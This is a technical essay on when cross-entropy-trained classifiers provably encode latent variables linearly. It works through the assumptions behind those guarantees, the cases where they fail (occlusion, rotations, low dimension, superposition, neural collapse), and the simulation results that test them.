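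A representation can keep all the information about the latents and still leave open how to parameterise them. *SplitJEPA* (2026) calls this long-standing problem "the central ambiguity of nonlinear latent-variable models". Knowing a variable's distribution doesn't resolve it. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, applying a variable's own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, and a second function can then give it any other distribution. Hyvärinen and Morioka accepted that their sources are meaningful only up to a strictly monotonic transformation.

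The best reply is that there are usually many more classes than latent variables. Taking one of the $K$ classes as a reference gives $K-1$ log-odds. As the $n$ latents vary, these log-odds trace out a surface of at most $n$ dimensions in a space of $K-1$ dimensions. This surface is usually curved, and then no choice of $n$ coordinates makes all the log-odds linear at once. In the example with different means and variances, the surface is a parabola, and relabelling $z$ cannot straighten it. So with 100 classes and five latents, the assumption of a log-linear posterior could easily be false.

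If the log-odds are linear in $z$ and also in some other coordinates $\varphi(z)$, then $Bz = B'\varphi(z)$. When the classes are varied enough for $B'$ to be invertible, $\varphi$ must therefore be linear. This argument fails for two classes, because some change of coordinates always makes a single log-odds linear.

This answers the objection that the theorem is empty, but it doesn't connect the theorem's coordinates to the ones people name, such as position in pixels or length in metres, which the experimenter chooses. When a probe finds that a network encodes position linearly, the theorem explains the result only if the labels' log-odds are linear in position, which someone has to check for that dataset.

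Assumptions about the generator can also fix the coordinates. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use "structural identifiability" to mean agreement with the true latent variables, as opposed to agreement between training runs. To obtain it, they assume that equal steps in the latents change the picture by roughly equal amounts. Their example is a white square on a black background. Sliding it slightly to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white on its right side and another black on its left, and the area of these strips doesn't depend on where the square is. Position in pixels therefore satisfies the assumption, but its cube does not. However, they prove the structural result for autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), not for classifiers.

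### Too few classes, or too little variety

$K$ classes have only $K-1$ independent log-odds, so the labels can determine at most $K-1$ directions in latent space. A yes-or-no label determines one, and the ten digit classes determine at most nine. Reizinger and colleagues tested this limit in simulations with DIET, which uses each example's index as its label. With only 10 clusters, $R^2$ was extremely poor for both 10 and 20 latent variables, for which the theorem requires at least 11 and 21 clusters respectively. Adding clusters raised $R^2$ until it levelled off.

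Even a little variety among the classes satisfies the theorem's assumption, but it may not be enough in practice. If the classes' weight vectors differ by only a small amount $\delta$ along some direction, ignoring that direction raises the expected loss only in proportion to $\delta^2$, so a network can come very close to the minimum without encoding it. An uneven layout of the classes isn't necessarily a problem. With 100 clusters and five latents, Reizinger and colleagues found no significant difference when they drew the cluster centres from a normal or Laplace distribution instead of spreading them evenly over the sphere.

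Their theorem also assumes that all classes are equally common, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. This assumption is easy to relax by giving the head an intercept for each class. If class $c$ makes up a fraction $\pi_c$ of the data, the log-odds of $c$ against $j$ gain the constant $\ln(\pi_c/\pi_j)$, which the intercepts can represent.

Simulations by Zhou and Klindt show why the intercepts matter. They used five exponentially distributed latents and let the product of the rates vary between classes, which adds a constant to each class's score. When these constants had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the $R^2$ of a linear probe fell from 0.995 to 0.960 without intercepts, but only to 0.990 with them.

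### Pictures that leave something out

If two settings of $z$ produce the same picture, no encoder can tell them apart. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, every paper with an identifiability guarantee assumed a one-to-one generator. Ordinary scenes easily violate this assumption. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) gives the example of a ball hidden behind either a tree or a robot, where the picture doesn't show which.

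When the ball is out of sight, the optimal prediction averages the label probabilities over the places where it might be, and an average of log-linear probabilities is not log-linear. Suppose that $z$ is −1 behind the tree and +1 behind the robot, that the log-odds between two classes are $4z$, and that the ball is behind the robot three times in four. The average of $z$ is 0.5, which would give log-odds of 2. But the probabilities average to $0.75 \times 0.982 + 0.25 \times 0.018 \approx 0.741$, which gives log-odds of about 1.05. The network therefore represents the picture as if the ball were at $z \approx 0.26$, which is neither a possible position nor the average one. Just before the ball vanishes behind the tree, the log-odds are close to −4, but the picture is almost identical to one with the ball out of sight, where they are about 1.05. The ideal encoder would have to jump between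 the two representations, which a continuous encoder can only approximate.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) considers pictures of two balls. A small ball can disappear behind a large one, so that a whole region of latent space produces the same picture. Two identical balls also allow different latents to produce the same picture, even when both are visible, because swapping their positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ changes nothing in the picture. The swap must then leave the log-odds unchanged, which a linear function does only if it gives both balls the same weight. Labels could therefore lead a network to encode the midpoint of the two balls linearly, but not the position of either one.

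### Angles and poses

A picture of an object turned by 360 degrees is the same as a picture of the unturned object. A continuous encoder can't output the angle itself, because it would have to give values near 0 and near 360 for almost identical pictures. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) makes this point and notes that the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes continuously as the object turns.

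The theorem can handle a single angle $\theta$ if we take $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as the latent variables, since a circle is a sphere with $n = 2$. Reizinger and colleagues' version doesn't cover an object with an orientation, a position and a size, because those variables together don't lie on a sphere. Zhou and Klindt's version does, with $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, position and size as latents, but only if the log-odds are linear in all of them. If a class is equally typical upright and upside down, its score depends on $\cos 2\theta$ instead, and the network will encode that.

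Reizinger and colleagues list the pose of a three-dimensional object as a case outside their assumptions. Three numbers are enough to specify a pose, but no continuous encoder with only three outputs can give every pose its own point. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) states the general rule that an encoder must be discontinuous when the representation has about as many dimensions as the true space but the true space doesn't fit inside it. Adding dimensions solves this. For example, the nine entries of a rotation matrix describe any pose continuously. But that makes nine latents instead of three, so the theorem requires at least ten classes instead of four.

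Symmetrical objects are harder still. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (2021) argues that an encoder that gave each angle its own point would therefore have to send one image to three points. The paper proves that no continuous encoder can give a finite group of transformations its own subspace that works for all images. The same problem arises with shapes that range from a square to a disc. The square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees and the disc looks the same at every angle, so the circle of possible orientations shrinks to a point as the shape becomes rounder.

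### Layers before the last

The theorem covers only the layer that feeds the linear head. If several layers lie between a representation and the class scores, one can distort the representation by any continuous invertible function and have the later layers undo the distortion. The predictions, and so the cross-entropy, stay the same. Training on labels alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an earlier layer is linear in the latent variables.

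Nelson and colleagues get a weaker result for earlier layers by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances. If the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, and the network's final outputs are the same in every training run, then the earlier representations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

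where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The square root makes this bound shrink slowly: reducing $L$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it only by a factor of about three. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, a lower $L$ did go with closer agreement between runs. For classifiers, though, this is agreement between networks and not with the true latent variables.

### Fewer dimensions than the labels need

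If the labels depend on $r$ directions and the representation has only $m < r$ dimensions, no encoder and head can reproduce the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.2 shows that the best encoder in this case is generically nonlinear. Keeping the $m$ most useful directions and dropping the others is a linear encoding, so it is generically not optimal.

They argue by contradiction. Suppose that a linear encoder $h(z) = Az$ with head $U$ minimised the loss. A flexible encoder can change its output near one value of $z$ without affecting the rest, so at a minimum no small change at any $z$ can help. This requires

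$$\sum_c q(c \mid z)\, u_c = \sum_c p(c \mid z)\, u_c,$$

where $q$ is the network's prediction and $p$ is the truth. Since $m < r$, the matrix $A$ sends some line of latent vectors to zero even though the labels change along it. The network predicts equal probabilities for all classes everywhere on this line, so the left side is constant. On the right, the true probabilities are proportional to exponentials that grow at a different rate for each class, and the two sides can match only if all the vectors $u_c$ are equal. But a head with equal rows always predicts equal probabilities, and some other linear encoder does better than that. The word "generically" excludes coincidences, such as two classes with identical weights. The theorem also assumes that the latents fill an open region of their space.

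The three classes on a circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees with $\kappa = 2$, illustrate the effect. Suppose the network has a single output $h$ and a head that scores classes A, B and C as $h$, 0 and $-h$. The condition becomes $q_A - q_C = p_A - p_C$. At the centre of A, $p_A - p_C$ is 0.864, so the best output is about 2.09. At the opposite point, $p_A - p_C$ is −0.463 and the best output is about −0.76, so the two outputs sum to 1.33. By symmetry, the outputs at the centre of C and its opposite point sum to −1.33. An encoder of the form $a \cdot z + b$ would give the same sum, $2b$, for every pair of opposite points, so the best encoder for this head is curved.

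Zhou and Klindt tested the prediction with eight latents, $r = 8$ and 64 classes. They trained a linear encoder and a network with three hidden layers, varying $m$ from 2 to 10, with ten random seeds for each setting. They drew the latents from three distributions: exponential, normal, and uniform on a sphere (which the theorem doesn't strictly cover, because a sphere has no interior). When $m$ was below 8, the nonlinear network came closer to the true probabilities than the linear encoder did, though the gap narrowed as $m$ approached 8. From $m = 8$ upwards, both matched the true probabilities almost exactly. Both encoders received the latents directly, so the experiment shows where the threshold is but doesn't test whether training can invert a generator. Zhou and Klindt also compared only losses and didn't measure how curved the nonlinear encoders were.

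Networks used in practice may fall on either side of the threshold. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so $r$ can be as high as 999. The image classifier ResNet-50 has a 2,048-dimensional representation, which is always enough, but the transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 dimensions.

### Synthetic tests

Reizinger and colleagues tested their supervised theorem on synthetic data generated to match its assumptions. They placed class vectors at random on a sphere, drew latents around each from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, and passed the latents through an invertible network to produce observations. They then trained a second network to predict the class from the observations. Its representation had as many dimensions as there were latents, so a linear probe couldn't score well by combining extra nonlinear functions of the latents. A near-perfect $R^2$ is therefore good evidence here that the network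 encodes the latents linearly. The table gives averages over five runs. Unless otherwise noted, there were five latents, 100 classes and a concentration $\kappa$ of 10.

| Setting | $R^2$ | Linear at the optimum, in theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 latents | 99.8% | yes |
| 10 latents | 97.2% | yes |
| 20 latents | 82.1% | yes |
| 10 classes | 97.5% | yes |
| $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5% | yes |
| Normal noise around the class vectors | 99.6% | yes |
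| Laplace noise around the class vectors | 85.4% | no |

The theorem doesn't predict the drop with more latents, because 100 classes are more than enough for 20 latents. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the drop to training. Once the network has learned a few features, it can predict the labels almost as well as possible, and the gradient becomes so small that the noise from finite batches outweighs it.

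They give a similar explanation for the drop at high concentration. At the centre of a class, the log-odds against a class 60 degrees away are $\kappa/2$, which means odds of about 150 to 1 at $\kappa = 10$ and 70 billion to 1 at $\kappa = 50$. Labels this certain carry very little information about where an example lies within its cluster. In the DIET version of the experiment, larger batches improved the scores at high concentration, which is consistent with training noise being a cause of the drop.

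Reizinger and colleagues list both normal and Laplace noise as violations of their assumptions, but only Laplace noise breaks the log-linear form of the posterior. The log-density of a normal distribution around $v_c$ is $-\lVert z - v_c \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, up to a constant. Expanding the square gives $v_c \cdot z/\sigma^2$ plus terms that are the same for every class, because all the $v_c$ have length 1. The log-odds are therefore exactly linear in $z$, as long as the latents are not then rescaled to the sphere.

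With Laplace noise, the log-density depends on absolute distances. For one latent and two classes centred at −1 and 1, with a scale of 1, the log-odds are $|z+1| - |z-1|$. This equals $2z$ between the centres but stays at −2 or 2 beyond them, where the labels carry no information about $z$. When Reizinger and colleagues cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution, $R^2$ rose, as this calculation would suggest.

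They also replaced a fraction of the class labels with random ones, and $R^2$ barely fell until more than 80% of the labels were random. They argue that random relabelling shouldn't change the optimal scores because it treats all classes alike, but this isn't quite right. In the three-class circle example, the true log-odds of A against C are 3 at both 0 and 60 degrees, but with 80% of labels random they become 0.49 and 0.29. The relabelled log-odds are thus no longer linear in $z$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the near-linear encoders found in this experiment.

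Zhou and Klindt (2026) broke other assumptions one at a time in simulations. They mainly tested a stronger property, that each neuron encodes one latent. To measure it, they matched neurons to latents and averaged the correlations, which gave 0.994 when all assumptions held. When the latents had a correlation of 0.5 within a class, the $R^2$ of a linear probe fell only from 0.995 to 0.971.

They also replaced the exponential distribution with others. With gamma distributions, the average correlation stayed at 0.990, which is high enough to imply a nearly linear encoding. If the classes share the gamma distribution's shape parameter, this change doesn't violate the assumption, because the log-odds are still linear in $z$. With log-normal distributions, the correlation fell to 0.668. Log-normal classes of equal spread have log-odds that are linear in $\ln z$, so a lower correlation with $z$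 is expected, but linear mixing of the latents would also lower it.

Randomly flipping the signs of the latents lowered the average correlation the most, to 0.049 when half the signs were flipped. The density of each latent then depends only on $|z|$, so the labels carry no information about the sign, and $|z|$ is uncorrelated with $z$. When a tenth of the signs were flipped, the correlation was 0.770, because most latents were still positive and $|z|$ still correlated fairly well with $z$.

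## What happens to latent variables that the labels do not depend on?

Suppose people label the pictures of a single object only by its shape, ignoring its position and size, so that $r = 1$. In Zhou and Klindt's version of the theorem, every optimal encoder still has the form

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*.$$

Since $A$ and $W^*$ both have rank $r$ and $UA = W^*$, they send the same latent directions to zero. Moving the object across the frame changes no label probability, so it doesn't change $Az$ either. The loss doesn't constrain the remainder $\nu(z)$, because the head's output doesn't depend on it. The cross-entropy would be the same whether $\nu(z)$ was zero, proportional to position, or a complicated function of position and size.

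The remainder $\nu(z)$ can occupy at most $m - r$ dimensions. If $m = r$, no dimensions remain for it, and the optimal encoder discards everything the labels don't depend on. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has at least 1,049 dimensions available for $\nu(z)$.

In the proof, $Az$ and $\nu(z)$ are also orthogonal, so $\lVert h(z) \rVert^2 = \lVert Az \rVert^2 + \lVert \nu(z) \rVert^2$. Even a slight penalty on large activations would therefore make $\nu = 0$ the best choice, whereas cross-entropy alone does not favour it.

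A probe can still predict an irrelevant variable from $Az$ if that variable correlates with a relevant one. For example, if position has a 0.6 correlation with the shape parameter, a linear probe for position reaches an $R^2$ of 0.36 from shape alone.

### What the predictions leave open

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) derives a general test from this freedom. The test applies to a class of models, each consisting of an encoder $f$ and a head $c$. A fiber is the set of all encoder-head pairs in the class that compute the same predictor, meaning the same output for every input. The predictor determines a property of the representation if and only if the property is constant on every fiber. This is because a property that is constant on a fiber has only one possible value for that predictor, while a property that varies on a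 fiber differs between two models with identical predictions.

To show that a property varies, Sevetlidis appends an arbitrary function $q(x)$ of the input to the representation and extends the head so that it ignores the addition:

$$f^q(x) = (f(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

Suppose we append $q(x)$ to a network's representation and add matching columns of zeros to its linear head $U$. The predictions don't change on any input. But if $q(x)$ is the object's position, a linear probe for position now scores perfectly, whatever it scored before. So we can't determine from a classifier's predictions whether position is linearly decodable, as long as the class of models contains the networks with and without $q(x)$.

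The combinations of latent variables that affect the labels pass the test, because every optimal pair satisfies $Uh(z) = W^* z$ when the rows of $U$ are centred.

Sevetlidis carried out the construction on five image datasets. One of them, OfficeHome, shows everyday objects in several visual styles. Appending a code for the style raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 0.667 to 1.000 and did not change how objects were classified. Sevetlidis points out that the arithmetic guarantees this outcome. A real network that receives only pixels might be unable to compute the appended code, but the theorem's idealised encoder can, because it can undo the generator and so compute any latent variable from the picture.

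We therefore need more than the predictions to draw conclusions about irrelevant latents. We can restrict the architecture (for instance, by setting $m = r$), find out which of the equivalent solutions training tends to select, or measure the representation directly.

Sevetlidis took such measurements on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, labeled by type of bird. Sevetlidis trained ten ResNet-18 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, with each of five methods, and chose settings that matched the validation accuracy and loss of ordinary training as closely as possible. The background probe is a linear classifier that distinguishes water from land, with a chance accuracy of 50%. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which the representation's variance is spread. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest combination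 of bird type and background.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 | 59.0% |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| Variational bottleneck (penalises information) | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 | 54.5% |
| Penalty for reacting to image alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 | 63.1% |
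| Supervised contrastive (groups images by class) | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 | 60.0% |

Networks of nearly equal accuracy had very different representations. Two of the methods concentrated the variance in about two dimensions, yet the background could still be decoded far better than chance. I would expect some of this decodability because most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so the background helps to predict the label and isn't irrelevant in the theorem's sense. The pretrained networks probably also encoded backgrounds before this training began.

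The networks also had similar accuracy but not identical predictions. They therefore don't share a fiber, so the study illustrates the criterion but doesn't test it. Worst-group accuracy was no better when the background was less decodable, though that measure varied by 8 to 12 points between seeds.

### What training does to irrelevant features

The loss allows a network to keep or drop irrelevant latents, so the outcome depends on the training process. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Each artificial picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained each network to classify images by one of these features, using seven values of each and keeping the three features uncorrelated. Then they froze the network and fitted linear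 decoders for all three.

Before any training, every feature was decodable above chance, and colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the target feature more decodable, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other two features became less decodable than in the untrained network, but stayed above chance (14.3%). In AlexNet, they also became less decodable from layer to layer towards the head.

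The last hidden layer of this AlexNet had 29 units, and seven classes need at most six dimensions, which leaves at least 23 free, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain this suppression. Weight decay may partly explain it, because it shrinks weights that don't help to reduce the loss. Complete erasure would require something like neural collapse, in which all representations of a class converge on their class mean.

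Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks can suppress a feature that predicts the label perfectly. When shape and colour were perfectly correlated in the training data, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. This is consistent with the theory, because log-odds that are a function of shape are then also a function of colour, and an encoder that computes only colour reaches the same loss. Whether the labels "depend on" a variable is therefore determined partly by the training data, not just by the labelling rule. In these experiments, the networks favoured whichever feature was more decodable before training.

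A further experiment used small networks with 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and half carried a hard one that requires an XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Decoders could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. But individual inputs from either half remained about 80% decodable, even when their feature was useless for predicting the label. A network may therefore retain the inputs needed to compute a complicated variable without computing the variable itself when the task doesn't require it.

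### Equally accurate, unequally strong

A network may also represent one variable much more strongly than another, even though its outputs depend on both and it computes both without error. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks with a separate output for each variable. In the simplest case, the easy variable was the value of one binary input, and the hard variable was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reached perfect accuracy on new examples for both.

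They measured a feature's strength by regressing the last hidden layer on it and taking the share of the layer's variance that the feature explained, which is the reverse $R^2$ for a single variable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article, reports that in a network of this kind the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

This is compatible with linear identifiability, which does not determine the lengths of the columns of $A$. For balanced and independent binary features, each feature's share of the variance is proportional to the squared length of its column. A ten-to-one ratio of variance therefore means that switching the easy feature moves the representation about 3.2 times as far as switching the hard one.

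The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks learn the easy feature first, and the gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first in their 2024 experiments. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It can build an XOR from "at least one" and "not both", or from "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and the variance then reflects these intermediate quantities. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

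Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. But simple features don't always dominate. ResNets that classified the colour, texture and shape of single objects represented shape most strongly, although they learned it last.

Variance is a poor guide to whether a network uses a variable. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the hard output for every test example, without affecting the easy one, by adding a multiple of the hard feature's direction to the representation. This took a smaller change than flipping the easy output did. But keeping only the top two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, preserved the easy feature perfectly and lost the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

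### More latent variables than dimensions

Labels can also depend on every latent variable, but only through a smaller number of combinations. With 16 latents and $r = 8$, for example, each latent may influence the labels, yet $z$ can change in eight independent directions without affecting them. The matrix $A$ maps those directions to zero, so infinitely many values of $z$ give the same $Az$. Recovering $z$ then requires knowing something more about it, such as that most of its entries are zero.

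Take three latents and two dimensions, and let the columns of $A$ point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The latent vector $(1, 0, 0)$ gives the representation $(1, 0)$, but so does $(1 + t, t, t)$ for any $t$. If we know that only one latent is active at a time, $t$ must be 0, and we recover $z$ exactly.

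A linear decoder can't use this knowledge. If the latents are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, the best linear decoder returns $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, the part of $z$ in the two directions $A$ preserves. In general, a linear decoder recovers the part of $z$ in $r$ of the $n$ directions, which for such latents contains a fraction $r/n$ of the variance. The average $R^2$ therefore can't exceed $r/n$, which is two thirds here.

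Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.4 extends the example to trained classifiers. Suppose at most $k$ of the latents $z$ are nonzero at once, and the labels depend on them through $A^* z$, where $A^*$ has $r$ rows and $W^* = U^* A^*$. Suppose also that any $2k$ columns of $A^*$ are linearly independent, which they call the spark condition. If the representation has at least $r$ dimensions, every optimal encoder has an $A$ that sends the same vectors to zero as $A^*$.

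If $A$ maps two latent vectors, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, to the same point, then it maps their difference to zero. This difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the spark condition implies that it is zero and the two vectors are equal. Because the head is known, we can project out $\nu(z)$, and $z$ is then the only vector with at most $k$ nonzero entries that fits the representation. Standard algorithms can find $z$ by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries, provided that $A^*$ meets a somewhat stricter condition called the null space property, which $A$ inherits.

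Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 latents, $r = 8$, 64 classes and one to three active latents. The encoder received the latents directly, as in their simulations with too few dimensions, but here it was linear. Given the learned $A$, the Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions, recovered the latents almost perfectly. Ordinary least squares levelled off at an $R^2$ of about $r/n = 0.5$, as the projection argument predicts.

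In a real network $A$ is unknown, so Zhou and Klindt also ran dictionary learning, which estimates $A$ and the sparse latents together from the representations alone. The average correlation between the estimated and true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent and notably lower with more.

### Linear encoding without linear decoding

Linear encoding and accurate linear decoding do not imply each other. In these examples the encoder is exactly linear, but no linear probe can decode the latents accurately. In the tetrahedron example, a linear probe decodes the latents perfectly even though the encoder isn't linear.

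The gap appears even when a network stores two features in one dimension, an example worked through in Shi, Li and colleagues' (2026) survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose the features $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and non-negative with equal variance, and the network stores them as $h = z_1 - z_2$. The squared correlation between $h$ and either feature is 1/2, so a linear decoder can recover each feature with an $R^2$ of at most 1/2. But whenever at most one feature is active, $\max(h, 0)$ equals $z_1$ and $\max(-h, 0)$ equals $z_2$. As the features become sparser, they are active together less often, and the $R^2$ of this nonlinear decoder approaches 1. A low score on a linear probe may therefore mean either that training suppressed a variable or that the network stored it with others in too few dimensions for a linear decoder to separate them.

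Garg and colleagues call the two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. Their finding that a linear decoder needs roughly $k^2$ dimensions, and not roughly $k$, comes from interference between features. A probe vector $b_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$b_i \cdot Az = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the $j$-th column of $A$. The sum is interference from the other active features. With $k$ features active and values between −1 and 1, overlaps below $\varepsilon/k$ keep the total interference below $\varepsilon$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ has to grow with $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better: a linear decoder needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{n}{k}$ dimensions. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can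 still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million latents with 100 active at once and get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A transformer layer with 4,096 dimensions would fall between the two. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these are rough orders of magnitude.

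Garg and colleagues also show that the directions that encode and read a feature can differ. A probe must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' columns, but it doesn't have to align with its own feature's column. They construct a case in which every $a_i$ is almost orthogonal to its $b_i$ and all the features can still be read accurately. A successful probe's weights may therefore be a poor vector to add when trying to change the variable. But if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the decoding error is small, the two directions must nearly coincide.

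Compression also complicates comparisons between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) considers systems that compress the same sparse latents with different matrices. Linear regression from one system to the other can give a low score even though both retain enough information to recover every latent. Two optimal classifiers trained on the same labels should not have this problem. By Theorem 4.4, their matrices have the same null space, so the parts of their representations that their heads use are linear functions of each other. This is not guaranteed for classifiers trained on different labels.

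Finding $A$ seems to be the hard part of sparse decoding in practice. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained decoders on some combinations of active latents and tested them on new ones. Linear probes that were perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new ones, because a boundary that is linear in $z$ need not be linear in $Az$. A sparse solver given the true matrix recovered the latents almost perfectly at every scale they tried. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers commonly train for this purpose, failed because they learned substantially wrong directions, and running the better solver with those directions didn't close the gap. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, however, solving for each input separately with a learned matrix beat one common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight classification datasets.

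## Does the result survive nearly certain labels and imperfect training?

The proof of linear encoding matches log-odds, so it needs true label probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and a network that reproduces them exactly. Standard image benchmarks rarely meet the first condition, because each photograph has one label that few people would dispute. No real training run meets the second, because engineers train on a finite dataset and stop at a finite loss.

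### Labels that leave no doubt

If the picture completely determines its label, the correct class has probability 1 and every other class 0. The true log-odds of the correct class are then infinite, and no finite matrix $W^*$ can produce them. The right-hand side of the equation that the proof relies on, $(u_c - u_j) \cdot h(z) = (w^*_c - w^*_j) \cdot z$, is therefore undefined.

Cross-entropy also has no minimum in this case. For a picture of class $c$, the loss is

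$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(u_c - u_j)\cdot f(x)}\Big).$$

Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, all the exponents are negative, and doubling the head $U$ makes them more negative. With two classes and log-odds of 2 in favour of the correct one, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the head once reduces the loss to 0.018, and doubling it twice reduces the loss to 0.0003. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no global minimiser for the theorem to describe. Any encoder, however curved, can get as close to zero loss as we like in this way if a linear head can separate the classes.

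The same problem arises when a picture's class is uncertain but the training set contains each picture only once. In the example of three classes on a circle, about one picture in eleven at the centre of class A belongs to another class. Each picture in the training set still has only one label, so a network large enough to memorise the labels can push its training loss towards zero. The theorem concerns the expected loss over all possible pictures and labels, which memorising does not minimise.

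Weight decay keeps the weights finite but makes the network's probabilities differ from the true ones. Label smoothing, a common training technique, creates a finite minimum by lowering the target for the correct class to $1 - \eta + \eta/K$ and raising the others to $\eta/K$. With ten classes and $\eta = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the log-odds of the correct class against any other should be $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$ for every picture in the class. If the representation has nine dimensions, these equations fix $h(z)$ completely, so every picture in a class must have the same representation. Graded labels therefore help recover the latents only if the grades vary from picture to picture, as they might if many people labelled each one.

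### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training set. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean representation of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. As the loss kept falling, four changes occurred together, which they named neural collapse:

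- Representations within each class converge on the class mean, so their covariance around it goes to zero.
- The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$. This is the widest equal spacing possible.
- The rows of the linear head line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
- The network's decision reduces to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

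Four equally spaced classes form a regular tetrahedron. If the four labels pair large or small with left or right, full collapse therefore gives the tetrahedron rather than the square, and parallelism is 0.

Full collapse would also erase all information about how the latents vary within a class. If $h(z) = \mu_c$ for every picture in class $c$, a probe has to give them all the same prediction, which is at best the average of the latents over the class.

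A linear probe can still score highly on a fully collapsed network, where all inputs in a class have the same representation. Suppose an object's position is uniform between 0 and 1, and the three labels are the left, middle and right thirds. The total variance of position is 1/12 and the variance within each third is 1/108, so the probe can reach an $R^2$ of 8/9. With ten equal strips it can reach 0.99. If the object's size has the same distribution in every class, a probe for size would score 0. To find out whether a network retains more than the class, an experimenter can fit and test the probe within a single class.

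A simple model explains why the representations converge. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the representation of each training picture as a free variable, with squared error in place of cross-entropy and a penalty on large representations. Replacing every representation in a class with the class average can't raise the error, because the error is convex in the representation, and it lowers the penalty unless the representations were already equal. Every optimum therefore has one point per class, whatever vectors encode the labels, including smoothed labels. The averaging step also works for cross-entropy, which is convex in the representation too.

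However, this model doesn't include the pictures themselves. A real encoder computes representations from pixels and can't change one picture's representation independently of the others. Pictures that look different may therefore keep different representations even if they share a label.

### Structure inside a collapsed class

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found this kind of leftover structure in a network trained on coarse labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse by the usual measures.

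They then tried to recover the original ten classes. Within each merged class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualisation method that keeps nearby points together, and split them into two clusters. They fitted a linear classifier on the frozen representations, using the clusters as labels. Because the clusters have no names, they tried every way of matching them to the original ten classes and reported the best accuracy. It was above 93% on test pictures, close to that of a classifier fitted with the true labels. The two clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

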